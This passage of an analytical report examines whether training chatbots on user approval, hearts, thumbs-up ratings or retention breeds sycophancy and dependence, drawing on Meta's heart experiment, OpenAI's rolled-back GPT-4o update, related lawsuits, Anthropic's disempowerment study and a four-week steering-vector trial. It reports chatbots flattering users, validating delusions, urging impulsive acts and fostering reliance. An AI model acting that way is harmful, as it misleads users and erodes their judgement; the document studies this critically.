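Safety scores also fell, by a similar amount in both tuned versions. The heart model sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, because people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request. The team tried filtering out such examples, which had little effect, and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate.

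The 28% rise is statistically solid. The evidence for the 9.7% rise is weaker (p = 0.034), especially because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, when one person may have sent many of them.

Both tuned chatbots became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses where one would worry most about dependence. Yet the chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and tended to close the conversation. Users often leave a heart when they say goodbye, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received one. The aggressive version sometimes repeated its farewell turn after turn, wishing users a fantastic day when they had typed gibberish.

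Training on user reactions doesn't have a consistent effect on how hard a chatbot is to leave. Chai's label favored replies that kept the conversation going, while Meta's favored a pleasant ending, and Meta AI did not become harder to leave.

Meta's live test reported hearts but not retention, even though retention was the reason for choosing hearts. The team's own figures suggest that any effect would have been tiny. A rise of 28% takes hearts from 0.1% of messages to 0.128%, or 0.028 percentage points. Suppose that the first-day ratio counts hearts per message, and that leaving hearts really does cause people to return. The odds of returning would then be multiplied by

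$$1.08^{\,0.028/10}\approx 1.0002$$

which is an increase of about 0.02%. The link with retention is therefore a weak argument for expecting long-term satisfaction from more hearts. The researchers also warned that retention is difficult to predict from individual replies, because it is such a long-term signal, and they left training on retention or trust for future work.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

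In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it made the model flatter users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fuller of OpenAI's two accounts, explains that the company tunes its models using several rewards at once, for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT. It also included changes to memory and fresher training data.

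Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's checks before launch had mixed results. The new model generally scored well on the company's standard tests. A small number of users tried it in a live comparison and seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of the launch checks tested for sycophancy, although some OpenAI researchers were working on the problem. The company decided to trust the users' reactions over the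 testers' concerns.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began fully restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first post, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction, which it did not define.

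*The New York Times* later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the share of people returning daily or weekly had by then become an important measure inside the company. Engineers had made many candidate updates and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that people preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought its replies did too much to prolong conversations and contained too much praise.

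If the employees' account is right, the thumbs data and return visits both favoured the flattering version. Although return visits are a slightly later outcome than a thumbs-up, tracking them did not correct the bias in the thumbs data and made OpenAI more confident in its mistake.

After the release, ChatGPT's most vocal users complained almost at once. One asked a mocking question about a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT answered that the idea had potential. The people in the live comparison may have been less critical than those who complain online. Or a single flattering reply may be pleasant, with the pattern becoming obvious only when people see many replies or share screenshots. A thumbs-up on one reply would not reveal that pattern. Neither account includes the data needed to choose between these explanations.

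The episode is the best public example of the first three links working together in a major product, but it isn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and has not published a comparison of the update with and without the thumbs reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams inside the company traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users liked. OpenAI also blames short-term feedback in its posts, but in the fuller one it describes the thumbs reward as one of several changes that together may have caused the problem. Because HH was the default for only a few days, the episode provides almost no evidence about what weeks of flattery do to people.

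The problem remained after the rollback. OpenAI returned to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the March update was one of them. The company kept that update because it didn't want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The fifth link has to compare whole chatbots because the same update brought both sycophancy and abilities that people wanted.

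In an excerpt of their article published by the MIT Media Lab, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers who had worked on OpenAI's trial with MIT suggested nudging people to take a break during very long sessions. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, they write, and the idea lapsed for months until reports of severe effects on users reached the company.

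In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, and some users found it cold. By October Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied the allegations and argued that Adam's misuse of the product had caused or contributed to the harm, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. Seven more suits, filed in November, allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic and manipulative, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces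 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*.

The number of lawsuits has grown since. By June 2026, a coordinated proceeding in California included at least 18 suits, and Florida had become the first state to sue, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Eight more states sued on 14 October, and private plaintiffs filed five more cases that week, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging in ways that lead people to trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforces dangerous beliefs. Geo.tv's *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) notes that no court has established these claims. *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's response, which was that no system is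 perfect and that the company has protections for teenagers.

On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that families in a San Francisco court were still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

Few of these claims are about the April 2025 update, which lasted only days. One suit from June 2026 describes conversations between January 2024 and July 2025, a period that begins before GPT-4o existed. The plaintiffs allege more broadly that OpenAI built and released a product that put engagement ahead of safety over many months.

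Even a verdict against OpenAI would leave much of the fourth and fifth links unproven. A chat log can show that ChatGPT gave someone terrible advice, but not what the same person would have done with a chatbot that OpenAI had tuned differently. Lawyers also bring the cases with the worst outcomes, so the suits can't show how common such outcomes are. The suits could still produce useful evidence if they make the results of OpenAI's internal comparisons public.

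### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. Thousands of users protested, and Altman restored it for paying subscribers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). OpenAI removed it again on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). The figure understates demand, because people who didn't pay couldn't choose it. Clubic calculated that 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people.

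A petition to keep GPT-4o gathered more than 20,000 signatures. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts from the first protest. Over a third described GPT-4o as more than a tool, and over a fifth called it a companion, according to National Herald's *OpenAI retires GPT-4o, sparking backlash from devoted users*. The campaign was still going in October 2026. In *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports that a supporter proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so people could run it without the company. The oldest version available to developers was due to close on 23 October.

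People who protest are a small and unusual group, and missing a product doesn't prove dependence on it. Clubic quotes one user who valued GPT-4o's ideas as a creative partner. Another wrote from the office, moving between panic and tears, and asked how she was supposed to work. The company's figures would have counted each as a retained user, though the first may have lost a good tool and the second sounds more like someone who had come to need it.

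### Why retention can't separate benefit from dependence

OpenAI's spokesperson told the *Times* that the company watches whether people return "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This defence has some merit, because someone who follows a chatbot's advice, finds that it was wrong and stops using the chatbot has given a kind of hindsight feedback. A chatbot that did nothing but deceive its users, like the shopping assistant in the previous section, would presumably lose many of them once their televisions arrived. Retention can therefore reveal failures that thumbs-up ratings miss, if users notice those failures and blame the chatbot for them.

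Dependence also brings users back, and may do so more reliably than convenience does. Some benefits lower retention. A student who learns to fix her own paragraphs no longer needs a chatbot's help with them, and someone who grows more confident may spend the evening with friends instead of chatting with it.

The formula from the first section shows what happens when a developer tunes for retention anyway. Suppose that a reply y raises a user's chance of returning by B(y) because it benefits her and by D(y) because it makes her more dependent. The reward is then r = B + D. Suppose also, to keep the sums simple, that dependence harms her as much as an equal amount of benefit helps, so that L = B − D. As tuning gets stronger, her average later outcome changes at the rate

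$$\mathrm{Cov}_\eta(B+D,\;B-D)=\mathrm{Var}_\eta(B)-\mathrm{Var}_\eta(D)$$

because the two cross terms cancel. She gains if the chatbot's possible replies differ more in how much they benefit her, and loses if they differ more in how dependent they make her.

If the variance of B is 4, the variance of D is 1 and the two are uncorrelated, the rate is +3 and tuning for retention helps users. If the variances are swapped, the rate is −3 and tuning harms them. The variance of the reward is 5 in both cases, so a developer who looks only at how replies affect retention would see the same spread of scores and the same initial rise in retention whether users were gaining or losing.

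The balance probably varies between uses. Replies to a request for spreadsheet help differ mostly in benefit, because some contain a working formula and others don't. Almost any friendly reply gives some comfort to a lonely person who wants to talk late at night, so replies may differ more in how strongly they draw that person back the next evening. Retention would then be a reasonable target for an office assistant but a risky one for a companion app, though no one has measured how much replies vary in benefit or in pull for either use.

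Retention also leaves the credit assignment problem mostly unsolved, because it gives one result per user after what may be hundreds of replies. It is therefore less suited to scoring a particular reply than to choosing between whole versions of a chatbot, which is how Chai and OpenAI both used it. Retention shows which version people come back to, but the company still has to find out whether coming back makes them better off.

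None of the three companies reported a measure of wellbeing in the live tests described here. Chai measured only engagement and approval. Meta reported heart reactions from users, and its helpfulness and safety scores came from models that judged text. OpenAI listed thumbs ratings, preferences and usage patterns. Its other checks included questions about suicide and health, but they tested the model's answers rather than users' outcomes.

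OpenAI, at least, could have measured users' emotional wellbeing, since it had already studied it with MIT over a month. A company that compares two versions of a chatbot could send both groups the same short questionnaire at the end. It would also have to reach people who had stopped using the chatbot, because some may have left because they were disappointed and others because they no longer needed it.

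## Claude users' ratings and a preference model put to the test

Researchers can also use conversation logs to check whether people approve of replies that may be bad for them. Sharma and colleagues used a language model to find conversations with Claude that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt values that aren't their own or act in ways they regret, and checked how users had rated them. They also tested whether a preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) favours replies that create these risks.

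### Potential and actualised harm

Sharma and colleagues count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, in three forms:

- Reality distortion potential: the chatbot could distort what the user believes, for example by confirming that her colleagues are spying on her.
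- Value judgement distortion potential: the user leaves moral judgements to the chatbot, for example by asking it whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential: the user hands over decisions or actions that ought to express her values, for example by asking for a break-up message that she can send word for word.

The potential for harm does not mean that harm has occurred. The researchers compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it. A doctor could abuse that position, but a good one acts in the patient's interest. Likewise, the break-up message may say exactly what the user meant.

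The researchers called disempowerment "actualised" if the transcript contained signs that it had happened, with different standards for its three forms. For actions, the user had to say that she had acted on the chatbot's guidance and that she regretted it or had gone against her own judgement. For value judgements, she had to adopt a view from the chatbot and later disown it. For beliefs, it was enough, even without regret, that she said the conversation had convinced her of something false or that she had acted on it.

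### How often Claude conversations carry these risks

The main sample contained almost 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, discarded those that looked irrelevant, such as requests to fix code, which left 110,233. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form of potential. Anthropic gives these approximate rates for the whole sample:

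| Form of potential | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgement distortion | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software. Opus found signs of actualised reality distortion in about 720 conversations (0.048% of the total) and of actualised action distortion in about 270 (0.018%). It found no actualised value judgement distortion.

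The researchers also looked for reliance, which is closer to dependence as defined in the first section. About 1 conversation in 2,500 showed severe reliance, such as users asking whether to shower or eat first. This is a share of conversations, not people, so someone who consults Claude forty times a day has more chances to be counted.

The rates for severe cases are uncertain because they are so low. To check Opus, one person labelled 50 conversations on seven scales. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. But the researchers had deliberately included many severe cases, so the check can't measure how often Opus wrongly rates an ordinary conversation as severe. If it did so for reality distortion in just 1% of the 110,233 conversations, there would be about 1,100 false alarms, almost as many as the roughly 1,140 severe cases it reported. Haiku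 made the opposite error in a separate check, discarding about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe on some form of potential.

### Higher ratings for riskier conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined 563,612 interactions from October 2024 to November 2025 that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Of these ratings, 79.8% were positive. For all three forms, interactions with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than this average. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it isn't merely a result of people rating personal advice more generously than code.

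The study compared ratings of these conversations with the average rated interaction, which involved other people with other requests. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes the result as users rating these conversations above "a baseline helpful assistant", but the study had no such assistant. A woman who asks whether her partner is manipulative, and hears that he is, may press thumbs-up, but that doesn't show how she would have rated a more careful answer. Like Meta's comparison of people who did and didn't leave hearts, this one doesn't estimate how ratings vary across replies to the same prompt. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) come closer, because they compare people's reactions to validating and less validating replies.

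The researchers' method of selecting conversations may also have favoured satisfied users. Haiku's instructions list pushback from the user as a sign of healthy use, which counts towards discarding a conversation. They list a lack of pushback, and gratitude out of proportion to the help given, as reasons to keep it. Users who argue with Claude are presumably less likely to press thumbs-up, so the potential that Opus later rated was probably already more common among satisfied users.

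Timing could add to the gap. Users rated 77.8% of interactions positively up to May 2025 and 82.9% from June onwards, and disempowerment potential also became more common, rising sharply around June. If it were three times as common in the later period and had no effect on ratings, interactions with disempowerment potential would still have received 81.2% thumbs-up, 1.4 points above the overall average, because a larger share of them came from the later months, when ratings were higher.

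The increase in potential is hard to explain. It roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it unfolded over several months. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Or people may have left fewer ratings about basic mistakes as the models made fewer of them, so that personal conversations made up more of the sample.

Sharma and colleagues found another possible sign of user preference in the topics of the rated interactions. In months when mental health and psychology made up more of the rated interactions, a larger share of all rated interactions had disempowerment potential (a correlation of 0.92). The correlation for software development was −0.92. But the analysis covers only about 14 months, and any two quantities that both rise over a year will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

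As the researchers argue, if users noticed disempowerment potential and disliked it, their ratings should show it. The ratings don't, so a developer who monitors thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, or uses them as a training reward as OpenAI did, can't count on users to flag these conversations.

### When users can report harm

Interactions with signs of actualised action or value judgement distortion received far fewer thumbs-up than average, but those with signs of actualised reality distortion still received more than average.

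Part of this contrast follows from the definitions. The researchers counted an action or a value judgement only if the user had expressed regret or something similar, and people who have just told a chatbot they regret what it led them to do will seldom press thumbs-up. For beliefs, the evidence could be a remark such as "you've opened my eyes", which is close to a compliment. The result for value judgements is also uncertain, because the researchers couldn't find any genuine examples when they were testing that classifier, so they couldn't check the cases it later flagged in the ratings data.

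But users can discover some mistakes more easily than others. Someone who sends her sister an angry message that Claude wrote will learn within hours how her sister took it, while someone who comes to believe that her neighbours are watching her may never see evidence that convinces her otherwise. Most people in the second position continued to express their belief, even when they had lost money or damaged relationships by acting on it. Asking both women for a rating a month later would probably reveal the first mistake but miss the second, because a false belief can distort the later rating too.

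Even regret often comes too late to affect the rating. Opus read only the part of the conversation before the rated message. If a user presses thumbs-up on Monday and regrets her message on Wednesday, she still counts as satisfied in the data unless she goes back and rates the conversation again. In the December sample, 13,172 conversations had moderate or severe action distortion potential. About 270 conversations showed signs of actualised harm, equal to about 2% of that number. If the ratings data are similar, a thumbs-down on every one of these cases would lower the group's average rating by no more than about two percentage points.

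Dependence can also lead to regret, and the researchers counted remarks such as "I've become too reliant on you for decisions" as actualised action distortion. But they did not report separate ratings for conversations that showed reliance, so the study doesn't show whether people who are becoming dependent on Claude rate it more highly.

### Choosing the best of 32 replies

Best-of-N sampling, which Chai's app used with four replies, is also a quick way to find out what kinds of replies a reward model scores highly. The researcher generates N replies to the same prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. With N = 1 there is no selection, and increasing N resembles stronger preference tuning.

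To find prompts that invite disempowering replies, Sharma and colleagues had Opus 4.5 write 3,600 conversations, each ending in a message such as a request to make a decision for the user. Haiku 4.5, instructed to validate users and tell them what to do, then wrote ten replies to each, and the researchers kept the 360 prompts that most reliably drew disempowering replies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of these prompts without such instructions. Opus judged whether each reply supported disempowerment, for example by confirming a false belief or taking over a decision.

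The researchers then selected replies in three ways. One used a standard preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The other two used Opus's judgements directly, one to avoid disempowering replies whenever possible and the other to always choose them.

Suppose that a share p of the replies to a prompt are disempowering. If N replies are drawn independently, the chance that the selected one is disempowering is

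$$\text{seeking: } 1-(1-p)^N,\qquad \text{avoiding: } p^N,\qquad \text{indifferent: } p$$

For an invented p of 30%, the chances are:

| N | Seeking | Avoiding | Indifferent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 9% | 30% |
| 4 | 76% | 0.8% | 30% |
| 32 | almost 100% | almost 0% | 30% |

The standard preference model's results were much like those in the last column. The share of chosen replies that were disempowering changed little as N, the number of replies to choose from, grew. It would have climbed if the model had tended to score such replies higher than others. In the terms of the first section, the covariance between the score and disempowerment was close to zero on average, so tuning a model to raise the score should have little effect on how often it gives disempowering replies to these prompts.

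Sharma and colleagues also report that the preference model sometimes scored a disempowering reply above an alternative that was not disempowering. A model that scored replies at random would do the same. The result is still worrying because the preference model's scores won't counteract any other part of training that makes such replies more common.

This test improves on the thumbs data by comparing replies to the same prompt. The two results may differ for that reason, or because the preference model's scores also reflect honesty and harmlessness, which a thumbs-up may not. The test can't separate these explanations.

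### What the flat curve could hide

Strong preferences on individual prompts may cancel out and leave an average near zero. The paper includes four pairs of replies in which the disempowering one scored higher. In one, a user who is behind on a report and hasn't eaten by the afternoon asks Claude to "just decide for me". Both replies tell her to stop and eat. The reply that gives firm orders scored 0.838, and the one that leaves the decision to her scored −0.139. If these scores follow the Bradley-Terry formula, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. The researchers picked these pairs as illustrations, so they don't show how common such preferences are.

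The example also raises a doubt about what the test measures. Telling a hungry, tired person who asks for a decision to have a banana probably does her no harm. The judge counted the reply as disempowering because it bypassed her own judgement. A habit of asking for such orders might weaken that judgement over months, but the experiment doesn't test this fourth link in the chain.

The judge was unreliable too. The researchers found replies that had received different labels for no apparent reason, and others whose labels differed only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". Random labelling errors make a real change look smaller. If Opus mislabelled one reply in five at random, a real rise of 10 percentage points would appear as a rise of 6. The two artificial selectors can't rule out this problem, because they used the same labels and their results would have diverged even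 if the labels had been meaningless.

Sonnet 4.5 had also been through Anthropic's training before it wrote the replies. If earlier preference tuning had made it more or less directive, that change would already be present at N = 1, so the flat curve measures only the effect of further selection.

### Evidence from other chatbots

Anthropic believes that these patterns are not unique to Claude. No known study has repeated the ratings analysis or the preference-model test on another developer's models, but related studies have found similar replies from other chatbots. *DelusionEval* (2026), a benchmark for chatbot behaviour linked to delusions, includes an exchange in which xAI's Grok 4 told a user that a false memory was an "energetic implant". In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), 37.5% of the chatbots' messages ascribed grand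 significance to the user. That study covers people whose conversations had become delusional, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary use. To repeat the ratings analysis, researchers would also need to know which conversations users liked.

Repeating the study with the same design would still miss harm that builds up across conversations. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that checking single answers before launch is inadequate because a chatbot gains influence as its user stops second-guessing it. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges, and suggests studying users over time.

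Another reason to want a replication is that the study was not fully independent of Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues presented it at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the lead author, who conducted all the experimental analysis, worked at the company, and Claude models did most of the labelling. The findings are unfavourable to Anthropic, which makes deliberate bias less likely. Anthropic has published the classification prompts, so another developer could apply them to its own rated conversations. Outside researchers would first have to persuade a developer to share such conversations, or ask users to donate them.

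## A four-week trial of relationship-seeking chatbots

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned people to chatbots, which researchers who study conversation logs can't do. Participants talked to their chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The team, from the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute, asked them on the first and twentieth days how engaging they found it. Of the work described so far, this comes closest to directly comparing short-term with longer-term approval.

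The chatbots differed in relationship-seeking, which means behaving as a social partner would. A relationship-seeking chatbot may joke, claim feelings or life experience, disclose more about itself over time and show an interest in the relationship. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues had argued in an earlier paper, *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, that people would perceive deeper relationships with AI as it became more personalised.

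### How the researchers set the dose

As a language model reads text, each of its layers turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations at one layer to strengthen some behaviour. Kirk and colleagues added theirs at layer 31 of Llama-3.1-70B:

$$h' = h+\lambda v$$

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. The trial set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 or +1. The chatbot was most formal at −1 and most social at +1, and at 0 it was ordinary Llama.

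To find v, the researchers had three language models write thousands of test cases, each with a relationship-seeking and a relationship-avoiding reply to the same message. They then adjusted v to minimise

$$-\log\sigma\big(d\,\beta\,(g_T-g_O)\big)$$

where $g_T$ is the amount by which adding dv raises the log-probability of the relationship-seeking reply, $g_O$ is the same amount for the other reply, and β is a constant. The value of d is +1 or −1 at random, so the vector learns to produce the trait when added and its opposite when subtracted. The formula has the same shape as the Bradley-Terry fit used in preference tuning. But the pairs were labelled by the trait itself, and nobody's opinion of which reply was better entered into it.

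A written instruction to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can persuade a chatbot to ignore it. When simulated users asked instructed chatbots to be less friendly, the chatbots' relationship-seeking scores fell by about 4 points on a ten-point scale. The scores of chatbots steered at λ = ±1.5 moved by less than 0.25 points. The trial used weaker doses, so its participants may have had somewhat more influence. Unsteered Llama (λ = 0) was also easy to persuade, which is one reason the main analysis leaves it out and compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones.

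The vector changed sycophancy as well as the intended trait. Sycophancy scores rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = +1.5, while scores for knowledge, reasoning and mathematics stayed roughly level between λ = −1 and λ = +1. People with a more social chatbot therefore probably also got more unwarranted agreement, and the trial can't separate their effects. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a similar side effect in five models that researchers retrained to sound warmer. The warm versions were about 40% more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, while versions retrained to sound colder remained as accurate as the originals.

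### Who talked to which chatbot

The four-week trial had 2,028 participants according to the revised version of the paper, two more than in the first version. They were UK adults, recruited to be representative of the census. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a topic (emotional and personal matters or UK policy debates) and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. Conversations lasted five to ten minutes, or 100 to 200 minutes in total over 20 weekdays. The completion rate was 89%.

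Another 1,506 people from the same pool had one session and answered the closing questions a month later. The researchers randomly assigned chatbots within this group too, but they did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday may differ from people who sign up for a single chat, so comparisons between the two groups can't establish the effect of the extra weeks.

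### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish the pleasure an experience gives ("liking") from the drive to seek it again ("wanting"). The two usually go together, but in gambling or drug addiction, someone may keep wanting a thing while liking it less and less. To measure liking, Kirk and colleagues asked people after every conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. To measure wanting, they asked each week how sad people felt when conversations ended, which they call separation distress. Before and after the trial, they also asked how likely people were to seek companionship or emotional support from AI.

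The table gives average differences between the relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Likeable | +7.4 |
| Engaging | +5.4 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 |
| Separation distress | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the chatbot | +2.7 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 |
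| Future AI companionship | +5.8 |

The relationship-seeking chatbots' lead in engagingness shrank from 11 points after the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth session, a large change that the average does not show. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points a session, while those of the relationship-avoiding chatbots rose by 0.19. Slightly more than half of the narrowing therefore came from people warming to the relationship-avoiding chatbots, and the rest from people tiring of the relationship-seeking ones. Helpfulness ratings differed little between the two types throughout the month.

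Separation distress, by contrast, rose by about 1.9 points a week across the trial, and by an additional 0.61 points a week for each unit of λ. The average doses in the two groups were +0.75 and −0.75, so the gap between them widened by about 0.9 points a week. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot. Some may have been sorry that a paid daily routine was ending. That could explain a rise in every group, but not why it was steeper with relationship-seeking chatbots.

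Kirk and colleagues distinguish the attachment seen in the trial from healthy friendship, in which excitement also fades while attachment grows, though people don't usually call this dependence. They argue that a healthy friendship deepens in other ways too, whereas participants' sense of being understood fell during the month, and fell faster with relationship-seeking chatbots.

The trial is weaker evidence of dependence than the wanting scores suggest on their own. At the end of the month, people still found the relationship-seeking chatbots more engaging, so they may have wanted more AI companionship simply because they had enjoyed it more. The first section defines dependence as a need that the benefit doesn't explain, and enjoyment is a benefit. The "decoupling" in the paper is between two trends over time, in which the relationship-seeking trait strengthened wanting while part of its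 appeal wore off. At no point did people want the relationship-seeking chatbot more than the formal one while liking it less.

People who discussed emotional topics reported more reliance than those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from about 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. Their wish for future AI companionship was also about 7 points stronger. Giving the chatbot a memory had little effect on most measures.

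### The most appealing dose

Among the five doses, engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship were highest at λ = +0.5. People reacted less well to the stronger dose, λ = +1. Kirk and colleagues suggest that strong claims of emotion or lived experience put people off when they know they are talking to a machine.

If approval generally follows this curve, tuning a chatbot on users' approval gives some protection against extreme relationship-seeking, because approval falls past a certain level. But the level of relationship-seeking that users found most appealing in the trial was also the one with the strongest attachment, so a developer who tuned for approval would have maximised attachment too.

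Commercial chatbots may already be fairly close to it. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponds to λ = 0.27. The main comparison spans 1.5 units of λ on average, more than five times the distance between ordinary Llama and that median model, so making a typical commercial chatbot slightly more formal would probably change people's feelings by much less than the table shows.

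### Saying goodbye

People don't always report their feelings accurately, so the researchers added a test of behaviour. At the end of the trial, participants learned that the servers running their chatbot would be shut down. They could say goodbye to it or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so they earned nothing extra for the time they spent saying goodbye.

About 44% chose to say goodbye rather than leave immediately. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 among those who left immediately, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. After a single session, 28% said goodbye, but this is one of the comparisons the researchers did not randomise.

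In the main randomised comparison, the goodbye rate did not differ significantly between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding chatbots (p = 0.389). The rate peaked at moderate relationship-seeking, but it was also high at λ = −1. The researchers think people may have been curious how such a formal chatbot would respond to a farewell. Consistent with this, 15.8% of those who said goodbye to it felt more negative afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at the other doses. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. The goodbye behaviour therefore only partly supports the self-reports of wanting.

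### The dependency-like profile

Averages can hide people who react unusually, so Kirk and colleagues estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking and one for separation distress. They sorted people by whether each trend went up or down. The first version of the paper gives these shares:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

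The researchers regard the combination of rising wanting and falling liking as a sign of dependency formation. The revised version puts it at 23.0%.

The sorting uses only the direction of each trend, not its size, so the group includes people whose enjoyment fell slightly and whose sadness rose slightly. Wanting rose for 68.2% of participants in the table and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends were independent, 0.682 × 0.425, or 29%, of participants would show both. The actual share is lower because liking and wanting tended to move together. The size of the group is therefore not in itself evidence that the chatbots produced an unusual number of people with a dependency-like pattern.

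The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. The researchers express it as a number needed to harm (NNH), a measure from epidemiology:

$$\text{NNH}=\frac{1}{\text{risk in the exposed group}-\text{risk in the comparison group}}$$

In the revised version, one more person shows the profile for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one (an NNH of 23), a difference of 4.3 percentage points. The NNH is 11, a difference of 9.1 points, when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot are compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding one. In the first version, these NNHs were 20 and 12.

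A low NNH means that the "harm" is common, but it doesn't measure how serious the harm is. Doctors might calculate an NNH for strokes, but here the outcome is a pattern in questionnaire answers. The first estimate is also imprecise, since the one-sided p-value of 0.012 in the first version implies that the true NNH could plausibly be anywhere from about 11 to about 150.

Gausen (2025), in the AI Security Institute talk *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, describes the pattern as addiction-like. Kirk and colleagues themselves point out that a higher dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence, whereas the highest dose of relationship-seeking weakened attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports on a review of 12 studies of bonds with robots and chatbots that found too little evidence to establish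 true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction.

The trial did not establish that any group, including lonely people, responded differently to the combination of relationship-seeking and emotional topics. The researchers ran 104 tests for such differences, and none remained significant after correction for the number of tests. The trial may have been too small to find them, since detecting a difference between two effects takes far more people than detecting a single effect. Participants with worse social health at the start found the chatbots less engaging, yet expressed more desire for future AI companionship. Heavy users of AI scored about 11 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used it. Both groups had these higher scores whichever chatbot they used.

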